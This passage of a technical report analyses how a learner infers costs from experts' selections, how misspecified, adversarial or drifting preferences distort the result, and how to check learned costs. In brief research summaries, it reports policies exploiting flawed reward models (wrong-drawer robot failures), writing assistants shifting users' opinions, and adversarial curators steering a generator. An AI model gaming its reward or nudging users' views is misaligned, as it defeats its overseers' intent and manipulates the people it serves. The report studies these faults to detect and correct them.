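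*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that this pattern should be common. Suppose a model is continuous, meaning that small changes in the reward cause only small changes in the policy. If multiplying the reward by a positive number never changed the policy, the model would give the same policy for every reward, because any reward can be shrunk until it is almost zero. A useful continuous model therefore has to respond to the scale of the reward, and an error about scale doesn't change how the reward ranks policies.

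None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong description of how the environment responds to actions. Even a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to a reward function with dissimilar best policies, as Skalse and Abate showed after presuming the opposite in 2023.

### Why a small error can have a large effect

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no definitions with a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. It also gives an upper bound on how much a learner can lose by optimising the wrong reward, as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies.

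If the learner's discount factor differs at all from the person's, no model with the usual kind of discounting can guarantee a distance below 0.5, except in environments where actions make no difference. The reason is potential shaping. Suppose an agent can go straight to its destination or stop at a halfway point. Add 0.99x to the reward for the first step of the detour and subtract x from the reward for the second. For a person with a discount factor of 0.99, the two changes cancel. For a learner with a factor of 0.98, the detour gains 0.99x − 0.98x = 0.01x. Any x fits the person's behaviour equally well, and if x is 1,000 the detour gains 10, which may outweigh every real difference between the routes.

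A wrong model of the environment is just as dangerous. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where an agent that tries to go right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Rewarding each of these moves with 1 gives an average reward of 1, as does rewarding the straight move with −1 and each diagonal move with 2. With matching rewards for the other directions, the two reward functions lead to identical behaviour on the slippery grid. But on a grid where the agent always moves as intended, the first encourages it to go right and the second encourages it to go left.

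A third theorem shows that, for any continuous model, two reward functions can produce almost the same policy and still rank policies in opposite orders. The simplest example is a very small reward and its negative, because both make the person act almost at random. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't prevent this, since potential shaping can make a reward function large without affecting any choice.

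This third result is less worrying than the other two because it comes from cases where all policies earn nearly the same amount, so ranking them in the wrong order loses little in absolute terms. The errors from a wrong discount factor or environment have no such limit.

These are all worst-case results, and a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that prior knowledge of the reward may exclude such pairs, for instance if the learner knows that only one kind of step earns any reward. The average case may also be better. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that wrong models of people can cause large errors, but that these errors shrink as the models improve.

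### From policies to selections

The theorems about the three standard models concern people who choose actions, so they don't directly apply to an expert who selects finished runs. The reasoning about discounting carries over, because judgements of whole runs can't rule out shaping either. Jing and colleagues add up costs without discounting but allow any algorithm for improving the policy, and common algorithms discount. In the detour example, adding x to the cost of the first step and subtracting x from the second wouldn't change an undiscounted total, but it would change the total by 0.01x in an algorithm with a discount factor of 0.99.

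The general framework from 2023 also covers selection, because it applies to anything that a reward function determines, including acceptance probabilities. Suppose the assumed rule reveals everything the learner needs when the expert follows it. Skalse and Abate prove in Lemma 2.2 that the learner can still infer what it needs from an expert who follows a different rule if and only if that rule is the same as applying the assumed one to a harmlessly altered reward. If the learner needs the order of policies, an alteration is harmless when it leaves that order unchanged.

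Skalse and Abate don't apply the lemma to selection, but it is easy to apply when the learner assumes the rule exp(−C). If the expert actually follows exp(−2C), the learner's mistake is harmless, because doubling all costs doesn't change the order of policies. The mistake is also harmless if the expert judges decisions by their average result and keeps every risky run from the earlier example with probability exp(−5), whether or not it was lucky. The learner would then infer a cost of 5 for both outcomes. Both costs are wrong, but the average is right, so the order of policies is also right. If the expert applies a fixed standard, however, the learner could infer costs of 0, 0 and infinity when the true costs are 0, 1 and 2, which can change the order of policies.

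The Boltzmann model's wide tolerance doesn't extend to selection in random environments. Suppose the accident now costs 2.5, so the risky action costs 1.25 on average, while the safe one still costs 1. The expert keeps runs with probability 1/(1 + C), which always favours lower-cost runs, but the learner assumes the probability is exp(−C). It infers costs of 0 for a lucky run, 1.25 for an accident and 0.69 for a safe run. The risky action then appears to cost 0.63 on average, so the learner chooses it.

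An expert choosing between two actions would already have accounted for the chance of an accident, so the learner would only need to see which action the expert chose most often. When the expert judges finished runs instead, the learner itself has to average over the possible outcomes, so it needs to know how much they differ in cost as well as how they rank.

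## When experts err, disagree or change their minds

A learner can assume the correct selection rule and still infer the wrong cost if more than one expert marked the runs. Suppose a robot can drive along the left wall of a corridor, along the right wall or down the centre. Expert A prefers the left wall and expert B prefers the right. Each judges a random half of the pool by the cost-only rule, keeping a run with probability exp(−C).

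| | Left | Right | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to expert A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost to expert B | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Average cost | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average acceptance | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Cost inferred from the average acceptance | 0.68 | 0.68 | 2.00 |

A learner given only the combined marks ranks the centre run, the compromise, last, although all three runs have the same average cost. More data won't help, because a single expert with costs of 0.68, 0.68 and 2.00 would produce the same marks. The centre run would still rank last if its cost to each expert were only 1, half the average cost of a run along a wall.

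The error arises because the marks reflect the average of exp(−C) over the experts, and the learner takes the logarithm only afterwards. A run that one expert loves and the other hates is therefore accepted more often on average than a run with the same average cost that both find tolerable. If the experts' costs for a run follow a normal distribution with variance σ², the inferred cost is the average cost minus σ²/2, so the learner underestimates the average cost of runs the experts disagree about.

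If the data records which expert made each mark, the learner can infer a separate cost function for each expert and average them. But the scale of each expert's cost function remains unknown, so the learner can't distinguish an expert who cares more from one who is only more consistent.

Another remedy is to show every run to both experts and count only the runs that both keep. If the experts judge independently, both keep a run with probability exp(−C_A) × exp(−C_B), which depends on the sum of their costs. This probability is 0.018 for all three runs, so the learner correctly infers that the runs are equally good overall. The drawback is that only about one run in 55 passes.

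Four papers study what happens when imperfect selectors choose repeatedly. All extend the theory of Ferbach and colleagues, in which a single fixed preference makes a generator's output collapse onto the most preferred candidates. They describe the distribution that results when people pick one of K candidates, but not the cost a learner would infer from those choices. The consequences for inference and the robot examples below are this report's calculations from the papers' formulas.

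### Tastes that vary at random

The noise that Zhao and colleagues add to each candidate's reward represents both differences between people and one person's inconsistency. When K is very large, each round multiplies a candidate's share by a factor proportional to Q(x), the average of exp(reward + noise).

A panel of cost-only experts has the same effect if each run goes to an expert chosen at random. Q(x) is then the average acceptance probability, and the learner infers the cost −log Q(x). The results for very large K therefore apply directly to keep-or-drop marks.

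Zhao and colleagues prove that the loop converges to the candidates with the highest Q, provided that the first generator gives them some probability. For very large K, this holds even if people disagree more about some candidates than others. For smaller K, the proof requires the noise to have the same distribution for every candidate, and it is an open question whether the result holds without that condition.

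In the corridor, the loop nearly eliminates the centre run, which is the compromise. If the three runs start out equally common, the centre's share falls to 12 per cent after one selection and below 1 per cent after three. The learner then has almost no chance to discover that no expert considers the centre the worst option.

Reference data from outside the loop keeps the centre in the pool. If α is the share of reference data and p_ref its distribution, the limit for very large K is

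p*(x) = α × p_ref(x) / (1 − (1 − α) × Q(x)/c)

where c is the average of Q under p*. With α = 0.5 and equal numbers of each run in the reference data, the shares settle at 40 per cent left, 40 per cent right and 20 per cent centre. A learner that took these shares for the experts' target distribution would infer that the centre costs 0.7 more than either wall. It knows α and p_ref, however, so it can solve the formula for Q and recover the full gap of 1.3. That is the same gap as in the table, and it is still wrong as a statement about average cost. Reference data prevents the collapse without correcting the way the marks combine the experts' preferences.

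Reference data also makes the loop less sensitive to small errors. For K = 2 and α = 2/3, Zhao and colleagues show that changing every reward by at most 0.1 shifts the share of any group of outputs by at most five percentage points, however long the loop runs. This stability makes small preferences harder to measure. A difference of 0.01 in reward would move the shares by at most half a percentage point, and a learner would need roughly 40,000 runs to detect that shift reliably. Without reference data, repeated selection would eventually make the same difference obvious.

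### Careless and hostile selectors

Some marks don't reflect an honest judgement of the task. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) consider a population in which a share φ of the selectors follow a reward r̃ that differs from genuine users' reward r. Their motivating example is a company that recruits people to make bad choices on a competitor's platform.

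For very large K, their update formula gives the change in the average of exp(r) from one round to the next:

(1 − φ) × Var(exp(r)) / average of exp(r) + φ × Cov(exp(r), exp(r̃)) / average of exp(r̃)

The first term is the improvement due to genuine users, and it is never negative. The second term has the same sign as the covariance. If the stray selectors tend to favour the same outputs as genuine users, the covariance is positive and the average keeps rising. If the covariance is negative, the average rises only while the first term is larger in magnitude than the second.

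Suppose a good run costs genuine experts 0 and a bad one costs them 2, while these costs are reversed for stray selectors. If strays make 10 per cent of the picks, the good run's share still rises to 100 per cent. If they make 20 per cent, its share settles at 89 per cent, because genuine experts gain less from each further round as the bad run becomes rare.

Strays distort the inferred cost more than they distort the distribution. With keep-or-drop marks and 20 per cent strays, the good run is kept with probability 0.83 and the bad one with probability 0.31. The learner ranks the runs correctly but infers a cost gap of 1.0, half the true gap. If genuine experts disliked the bad run more, the inferred gap would grow only a little, because strays who prefer that run would still keep it. The inferred gap can't exceed log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4.

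Carelessness has a similar effect. An expert who marks one run in ten by tossing a coin keeps even the worst run 5 per cent of the time and drops even the best one equally often, so no run can appear to cost over log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 more than the best. Suppose a safe action costs 1, while a gamble costs 0 three times in four and 10 otherwise, for an average of 2.5. The learner infers a cost of 0.91 for the safe action and an average of 0.74 for the gamble, so it chooses the gamble. A learner that knew the error rate could subtract the accidental acceptances, but it would need a very large number of marks to measure how often the expert keeps a costly run on purpose.

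Wei and Zhang tested their theory on the CIFAR-10 photographs with a simulated user who ranked the ten classes from aeroplanes down to lorries. A reward model trained on labelled pairs of pictures selected 25,000 of every 50,000 that the generator produced. With correct labels, the share of aeroplanes grew. When the researchers reversed 20 per cent of the labels at random, the generator still produced a reasonable share of the user's favourite classes, but the average reward fluctuated and the results varied considerably between runs. When they instead reversed the 20 per cent that would do the most damage, the reward fell steadily and the lowest-ranked classes came to dominate, which suggests that the pattern of the errors mattered more than their number.

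Reference data alone doesn't fix this. Wei and Zhang derive a lower bound on the average of exp(r) when every round includes real data. If the covariance is negative, the bound is below the starting value and no longer guarantees an improvement. In their experiment, adding real photographs moved the mix of classes towards that of the photographs but didn't move it towards what users wanted. For a learner that infers a cost, extra runs change the pool, but the same proportion of marks is still wrong.

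### Two lasting camps

In the model of Zhao and colleagues, a person's taste can change from one candidate to the next, so there are no lasting groups with different tastes. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, study two groups whose preferences consistently differ. Each pick follows one reward with probability q and a competing reward with probability 1 − q. They prove that both groups' favourites can survive indefinitely without any reference data.

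The theorem for very large K requires three conditions. The two sets of favourites must not overlap, and each must have some probability at the start. Everything outside them must lose probability in every round. Finally, each camp must give the other's favourites a much lower reward than its own. If the gap is Δ, the *leakage* is κ = exp(−Δ), apart from a small correction for variation among the favourites. Both sets survive if q lies between κ₁ and 1 − κ₂, where κ₁ and κ₂ are the leakages for the two camps. The first set's share eventually lies between (q − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) and q/(1 − κ₂), which is close to q when leakage is low.

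In the corridor, both leakages are exp(−4) ≈ 0.018. If expert A makes 60 per cent of the picks, the theorem puts the final share of left runs between 59 and 61 per cent, and an exact calculation gives 60.4 per cent.

This result depends on the experts picking one of K candidates. Suppose A and B instead mark single runs as kept or dropped, with A judging 60 per cent of the pool, and the pool starts with equal numbers of left and right runs. The left share rises to 88 per cent after five rounds and 98 per cent after ten, because B keeps fewer runs as right runs become scarce and so has less influence over the next pool. When the experts pick one of K, A makes 60 per cent of the picks and B makes 40 per cent, whatever the candidates are. A designer who wants both preferences to survive could have each expert keep a fixed number of runs.

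The condition on everything outside the favourites matters for compromises. Falahati and colleagues note that a compromise may gain support from both camps, in which case the analysis has to treat it as another surviving region. With equal camps in the corridor, the centre disappears if its cost to each expert is above 0.68 and takes over completely if the cost is lower. Similarly, in a simulation in the paper, two groups of points remained separate when the camps' ideal points were far apart, but merged into a compromise when that distance fell below about 2.

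Falahati and colleagues interpret the surviving mixture as a fair bargain. When leakage vanishes, the mixture maximises a weighted product of the two camps' gains, where each camp measures its gain from the outcome in which the other gets everything. This is the *weighted Nash bargaining solution*, but only among mixtures of the two sets of favourites. If the centre cost each expert 1, both would prefer it to an even mixture of left and right, which costs each of them 2 on average, but repeated selection would still eliminate the centre.

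In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the smaller camp did worse than the theory predicts. Two simulated camps each preferred a different class of picture. With an even split, the output kept a fair variety of classes, with an entropy of 1.10. With a 70:30 split, the entropy was 0.036, almost the same as the 0.032 for a single preference. If the output had remained a 70:30 mixture of two classes, its entropy would have been 0.61. An entropy of 0.036 means that less than 1 per cent of the output fell outside the largest class. The theorem assumes unlimited data and perfect retraining, so a minority preference may be less secure in practice.

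A test with a small language model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, gave a more encouraging result for balanced camps. Over 30 rounds, selecting answers only for helpfulness or only for safety made them worse on the other measure. Alternating between the two at random kept both scores competitive.

A learner can easily misread a settled mixture. If it takes the 60.4 per cent share of left runs as the experts' target, it infers that going left costs 0.42 less than going right. That number mostly reflects how often each expert chooses. Doubling one expert's costs would hardly change it, although that expert would then have twice as much at stake. Comparing successive rounds doesn't reveal the problem, because the shares stop changing, just as they do when a single expert follows the relative rule and the learner has reached the target. To tell these cases apart, the learner needs a record of which expert made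 each choice.

### Preferences that follow the pool

Experts' preferences may also change because of what the learner shows them. Wei, Xie and colleagues model this in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026). They describe each output by a list of features and a person's taste by a matching list of weights. The reward is τ times the weighted sum of the features, where τ sets how consistently people choose the output with the higher sum. After each round, the weights move a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the generator's new output. As evidence of such drift, they cite research in which writing assistants with a built-in opinion shifted their users' views.

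In one example, a robot can go left or right. The expert starts with weights of 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right, but the robot goes left only 10 per cent of the time. With τ = 2, β = 0.5 and the cost-only rule, the expert soon gives right the larger weight.

| Round | Left share of the pool | Cost of going right minus cost of going left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 14% | −0.52 |
| 3 | 9% | −1.08 |
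| 4 | 3% | −1.47 |

A learner that compares each pool with the next infers the expert's current cost correctly every time, but by round 4 it has inferred a preference that its own behaviour created. Averaging the gaps from the first three rounds gives −0.40, the exact opposite of the expert's initial preference. The outcome depends on how fast the preference drifts. With β = 0.01, the left share would pass one half after seven selections and keep growing.

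Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, any single output can become a permanent end state, in which the generator produces nothing else and people's weights match that output's features. They also prove that the loop locks in to an output that starts with a large enough advantage. If the possible outputs have completely unrelated features, this second theorem applies only to an output that already makes up more than seven-eighths of the total, and only if people's weights are already close to its features.

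Lock-in happened from much weaker starting positions in their experiments. On CIFAR-10, simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes raised the share of aeroplanes from about 10 per cent to more than 95 per cent in 20 rounds, and users who preferred cats drove the output towards cats. When users initially preferred sport, over 90 per cent of the news items a small language model wrote were sports stories by round 10.

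These experiments are a weak test of drifting preferences, because β was only 0.01. After 20 rounds, the original weights still contributed 82 per cent of the current ones, so users with fixed preferences would have produced much the same collapse. In a separate run with β = 0.3, the varied early output diluted the preference for aeroplanes. The preference recovered as aeroplanes became more common, and the output still concentrated on them, but more slowly.

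With enough reference data, the generator and the users' preferences converge to a single joint equilibrium from any starting point. The proof requires that people's selections supply at most 0.28 per cent of the training data at τ = 1, and less than one part in ten billion at τ = 5, the value used in the experiments. In those experiments, 90 per cent reference data was enough to keep the ten classes nearly equal in frequency for 20 rounds, whether users began by preferring aeroplanes or cats. The output was stable, but the preferences moved too little to show that they were also converging.

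The choice of reference data also affects which classes appear in the output. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and lorries each to make up at least 8 per cent of it. All four fell short when the reference data was half the training data and evenly mixed across all ten classes, but exceeded the target when it was only a third and consisted almost entirely of those four. A designer could use the same approach to keep rare trajectories in the pool so the expert can continue to judge them.

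Wei and colleagues leave open what happens when several groups of users influence one another through a shared generator. Even for a single group, the expert's original cost cannot be recovered from the equilibrium that reference data guarantees, because every initial preference leads to the same final pool and the same final choices. A learner that needs the original cost has to rely on the earliest rounds, before the expert has seen much of its output.

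## Checking a learned cost before relying on it

Everything a learner infers from selections depends on the expert's selection rule, so the rule is the first thing to check, followed by the fitted cost and then the behaviour of new policies trained on that cost. As before, examples without a named source use invented numbers.

### Showing the same run in two pools

A *pool-swap test* places the same run in pools with different other runs to see whether the probability that an expert keeps it changes. The table gives this probability for a diagonal run of the three-run robot. It lists each pool by its shares of sideways, diagonal and forward runs. The quota expert keeps the best half of each pool.

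| Pool | Relative rule | Fixed-gap rule | Cost-only rule | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 33% | 33% | 50% | 100% |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 83% | 33% | 50% | 0% |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 17% | 33% | 50% | 50% |

Stable acceptance suggests a cost-only expert, although the fixed-gap rule or a fixed cut-off would also produce it. Shifting acceptance suggests the relative rule or a quota. The second pool distinguishes the relative rule from a quota because it is better than the first pool but contains no more diagonal runs. In the second pool, the quota expert drops every diagonal run, while the relative expert keeps more of them because M has fallen from 3 to 1.2. A relative expert who left M at 3 would still keep a third of the diagonal runs, and only the third pool would reveal the relative rule.

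Experts may also be stricter on some days than others. The check can guard against this by testing two kinds of run, since general strictness lowers both acceptance rates by the same factor.

The test needs a fair number of showings. For 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates p and q, a standard approximation for the number of showings in each pool is

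7.85 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (p − q)²

Telling a rate of 0.33 from a rate of 0.50 takes 7.85 × 0.471 / 0.0289 ≈ 128 showings per pool. With only ten per pool, the standard error of the difference would be 0.22, which is larger than the difference of 0.17. Telling 0.33 from 0.83 takes fewer than 20 showings per pool.

An expert who saw the same run 128 times would remember it and might repeat the earlier mark, so different runs of the same kind are better. If each pool of 30 runs contains nine diagonal ones, 15 pools of each make-up are enough. The expert would then make 900 marks in total, which would take about an hour at the 14 ratings a minute that White and colleagues measured for short clips.

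### Predicting marks the learner has not seen

To test the fitted cost, the designer sets aside some pools before fitting and uses the cost to predict which of their runs the expert keeps. The predictions are *calibrated* if, for example, the expert keeps 30 per cent of the runs predicted to have a 30 per cent chance of being kept. It is best to set aside whole pools, because under a quota the marks within a pool depend on one another.

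In the next table, the learner has the right costs and models the expert as keeping runs with probability exp(−C). The other columns give the share of runs that three different experts keep.

| Predicted | Follows exp(−C) | Keeps runs that cost less than 1 | Follows exp(−C), but tosses a coin for one run in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 100% | 82% |
| 70% | 70% | 100% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
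| 30% | 30% | 0% | 34% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 18% |

A sudden step in the observed share from 0 to 100 per cent indicates a threshold. Carelessness by the expert pulls the observed shares at both ends towards the middle. Overfitting can produce the same pattern because it makes the predictions too extreme, and it is the more likely cause if the predictions match the marks used for fitting much better than they match new ones. Small deviations mean little, since in a group of 100 runs with a prediction of 30 per cent, chance alone can put the observed share anywhere from 21 to 39 per cent.

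A flexible classifier can be calibrated even when the expert uses a threshold, because it can learn the step itself. In that case, predictions that are nearly all close to 0 or 1 suggest a threshold.

Good average predictions can also hide errors about the runs that matter most. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that score camera images of a robot at work. The robot had to open the middle drawer. One model, Robometer, scored a success above a failure 85 per cent of the time, but only 54 per cent of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. The average was high because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise. Training a policy on Robometer's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. On a physical robot, these failures rose from 8 to 24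 per cent of trials.

Luo and colleagues also found a way to predict such failures before training. When training penalises departures from the original policy, the best policy multiplies the probability of each run by an exponential of its reward. A kind of run therefore tends to become more common if it scores better than the runs it would replace. On a block-stacking task, they predicted which of three arrangements the policy would exploit. Wrong-block stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two.

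A similar check works for a cost learned from selections. The designer averages the fitted cost over each kind of run in the current pool and looks for kinds that the expert usually drops but whose average cost is below the pool's. Training on the fitted cost would probably produce more of these runs.

### Watching the pool from round to round

While the loop runs, the designer should track both the share of runs the expert keeps and the variety of the pool. One measure of variety is the exponential of the entropy, called the *effective number* of kinds. For the three-run robot, it is 3 if all three kinds are equally common and 1 if only one is left.

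As a learner overshoots its target under the fixed-gap rule, the expert keeps more of each pool, but the effective number of kinds falls over the first four rounds, from 2.8 to 2.5, then 1.6, then 1.2. Under the relative rule, the effective number settles at 2.5. A rising kept share is therefore a good sign only if variety holds steady. With a quota, the kept share never changes, so a loss of variety is the only sign of a collapse.

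Real runs don't divide cleanly into three kinds, but a program can group them by where they end or measure the spread of their speeds. It also helps to show some runs from round one again in later pools. If an expert who judges only by cost marks them differently, the expert's preferences have probably drifted.

### Training a new policy on the frozen cost

The policy's good behaviour is weak evidence that Jing and colleagues learned the target cost, although they cite it as a sign that they did. One reason is that they trained the policy and the cost together. At each stage, the cost only had to push the current policy in a useful direction, so it could be badly wrong about behaviour the policy no longer produced or had never tried.

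*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a second weakness. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent learns to rank A first, C second and B last. While A is reachable, the agent goes there, as the user wants, so its behaviour reveals no error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred option.

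A stronger check is to freeze the learned cost and use it to train a new policy from random starting weights. The expert then judges a mix of runs from the old and new policies. If the new policy has a low learned cost but the expert drops its runs, the learned cost is wrong. If the new policy's learned cost stays high, the training algorithm may have failed, and the test is inconclusive.

Gleave and colleagues trained new policies in this way in a simulated maze. They then moved the wall and trained again on the same frozen rewards. The table shows average returns under the true reward; higher returns (closer to zero) are better.

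| Source of the reward | Original policy | New policy, same maze | New policy, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Comparisons | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial IRL, state only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Adversarial IRL is the closest of these to the 2019 method. Its original policies did about as well as one trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on its learned reward failed even in the unchanged maze. The state-only result in the changed maze conflicts with the success Fu and colleagues reported on this task, possibly because the implementations differ.

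Rewards learned from comparisons can also fail when used to train a new policy. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used simulated comparisons to learn a reward for Half-Cheetah. They varied how long the original policy trained between batches of comparisons, while keeping the total number of comparisons fixed. Longer training improved the original policy but worsened new policies trained on the learned reward.

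With the largest training budget, 8 million steps, the comparisons were mostly of high-reward behaviour, whereas with 1 million they covered a wider range. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the learned reward overfitted to good behaviour and gave poor guidance to a new policy, which starts out behaving badly. Repeated selection narrows the pool similarly. If the expert follows the cost-only rule, a sensible precaution is to fit the final cost to marks from every round, including the early ones with many bad runs.

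Averaging several reward networks may also help. In a small two-room environment, the original policies mostly stayed in one room, so the learner had little data about the other. Single networks sometimes wrongly gave states there a high reward, and some new policies earned almost nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. They caution that methods that work in such small experiments may fail at a larger scale.

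In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used comparisons to correct a reward that a person had written. New policies trained on the corrected reward were close to optimal in simulations of traffic, blood glucose control and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during reward learning. Hatgis-Kessell et al. suggest training new policies for the number of steps used during reward learning, which avoids the problem but leaves the error in the reward. A check on a learned cost should therefore include at least one training run much longer than those used to learn it.

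The last step is to change the dynamics, for instance by moving a wall or changing a robot's weight, and retrain the policy with the learned cost frozen. If the cost works in the original environment but fails in the new one, it may contain shaping tied to the old dynamics, as costs learned by adversarial IRL often do.

### Measuring the distance between two costs

Checking a learned cost by training new policies on it is slow, and a failure can come from the training algorithm instead of the cost. When the true cost is known, as in a test with a simulated expert, a designer can compare the two costs without training a policy. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because two costs can differ by a scale factor or by shaping and still lead to the same best policies.

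Gleave and colleagues' *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC) removes these differences in two stages. It first replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, A and S′ are random states and actions. Shaping that lowers every reward for leaving state s also lowers R(s, A, S′), which the formula subtracts, so the two changes cancel. The other terms cancel the remaining effects of shaping. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

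The measured distance between a learned reward and the true one depends on the transitions used to compute it. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way state, where it is higher than the reward at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on transitions from a random policy and almost zero on transitions from an expert. When they mixed the two policies, the data included the false goal and the distance rose to 0.397. New policies trained on Mirage did as badly as those trained on the adversarial rewards.

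A related weakness is that EPIC's first stage combines states at random, including pairs that no action connects. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that this evaluates a learned reward outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that account for the environment's dynamics, including the distance used in Skalse and Abate's results on misspecification. STARC distances also ignore changes that leave the average reward of each action the same. With finitely many states and actions, they give a lower bound on the worst-case loss as well as the upper bound mentioned earlier, so the worst-case loss is small if and only if the distance is small. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation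 of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

Estimates from samples need careful reading. In the Reacher environment, the same study estimated a distance of 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2, between the true reward and a shaped version of it, although the correct distance is 0. A random reward scored 1.38, so the estimates ranked the two rewards correctly despite the error. The random reward's score is close to √2, the distance between two unrelated rewards of unit length. Skalse and Abate halve the scale and give 0.5 as the value for unrelated rewards, but half of √2 is about 0.71.

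When training takes too much compute, a simpler check is to compare how two rewards rank a large, varied set of trajectories, as *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) does.

With a real expert, there is no true cost to compare against. The designer can fit two costs to separate halves of the marks and measure the distance between the two costs. A large distance means the marks don't determine the cost. Agreement between them is less informative, because both costs depend on the same assumption about the selection rule and could be wrong in the same way.

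### Small tasks that isolate one fault

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces a set of small tasks that each test a learning program for one weakness. The tasks run quickly and use a known reward, so a developer can try them before recruiting an expert.

In RiskyPath, the agent chooses between a risky shortcut and a safe longer path. It tests for the error described earlier, in which the simple exponential model treats good luck as something the agent can choose.

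Another pair of tasks tests for a bias towards short or long runs. Each step earns +1 in one task, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in the other, so it should stop at once. Two of the three GAIL implementations that Freire and colleagues tried matched the expert on the first task but did worse than random on the second. The third had the opposite bias. An implementation of the 2019 method should have to pass both tasks, because the method's published policy update can introduce the same kind of bias.

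Freire and colleagues also found that a method based on comparisons could get stuck because its own policy generated the runs being compared. If the learner underestimated an unfamiliar good state, the policy avoided that state, so the learner never received the feedback needed to correct the estimate. Taking a random action 10 per cent of the time when generating runs gave the most stable results. The same change might help the 2019 method, though the learner would have to include the random actions in p_i.

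### When to ask a different question

Some failed checks call for more selections, but others show that selections can't provide the missing information.

| What the checks show | What to ask for | What the answers could settle |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold, or an expert who now keeps everything | Comparisons between kept runs | Which of two acceptable runs is better |
| Acceptance that changes with the pool | Comparisons | The order of two runs, whatever else is in the pool |
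| A kind of run that the expert never keeps | Ratings in a meaningful unit | How bad that kind of run is |
| Several rules or features that fit equally well | Reasons | Which one the expert used |

The unit an expert uses for ratings affects how much they reveal. An expert who discards every trajectory with an accident puts no upper limit on the cost of an accident, but might say that one accident is as bad as a ten-minute delay. That answer would supply the limit and fix the scale of the cost. Ratings from 1 to 5 reveal less, because the steps between them may be uneven. Baur and colleagues allow for this by letting the learner estimate the boundaries between ratings.

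An expert's reasons are most useful when two features always occur together. If every fast run in the pool is also smooth, the learner can't tell from the selections which quality the expert likes. The expert could also say whether a run was rejected because it was poor or because there were too many like it, which would help identify the relative rule. People may misreport their reasons, so the learner should check whether a stated reason improves its predictions of new marks.

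A designer can use the worst-case loss that Lazzati and Metelli calculate to tell when the current feedback is too weak for the intended use. If that loss is unacceptable, the designer needs more feedback or must accept a weaker guarantee. If further selections hardly reduce the loss, another kind of feedback is probably a better use of the expert's time.

Combining types of feedback can also protect against a wrong model of the expert. In two grid worlds, Baur and colleagues gave their learner wrong assumptions about one type of simulated feedback. When the affected type was comparisons, ratings or stop signals, a learner that used all four types kept at least 90 per cent of its performance, while learners that used only the affected type kept as little as 10 per cent. Wrong assumptions about demonstrations did more damage, and the combined learner kept only 38 to 50 per cent. When the total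 amount of feedback was fixed, however, a single informative type often did better than a mixture in the small grid worlds.

A designer who switches to comparisons can keep the cost already learned and correct it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare runs from a policy trained on the current reward with runs from a separate reference policy, which exposes behaviour that the reward wrongly favours. An untrained reference policy worked about as well as a realistic one. But the method needs a starting reward that contains some information about the task. When they started from a random reward in a small grid world, the method did not reach near-optimal performance, and they recommend learning a reward from scratch in such cases.
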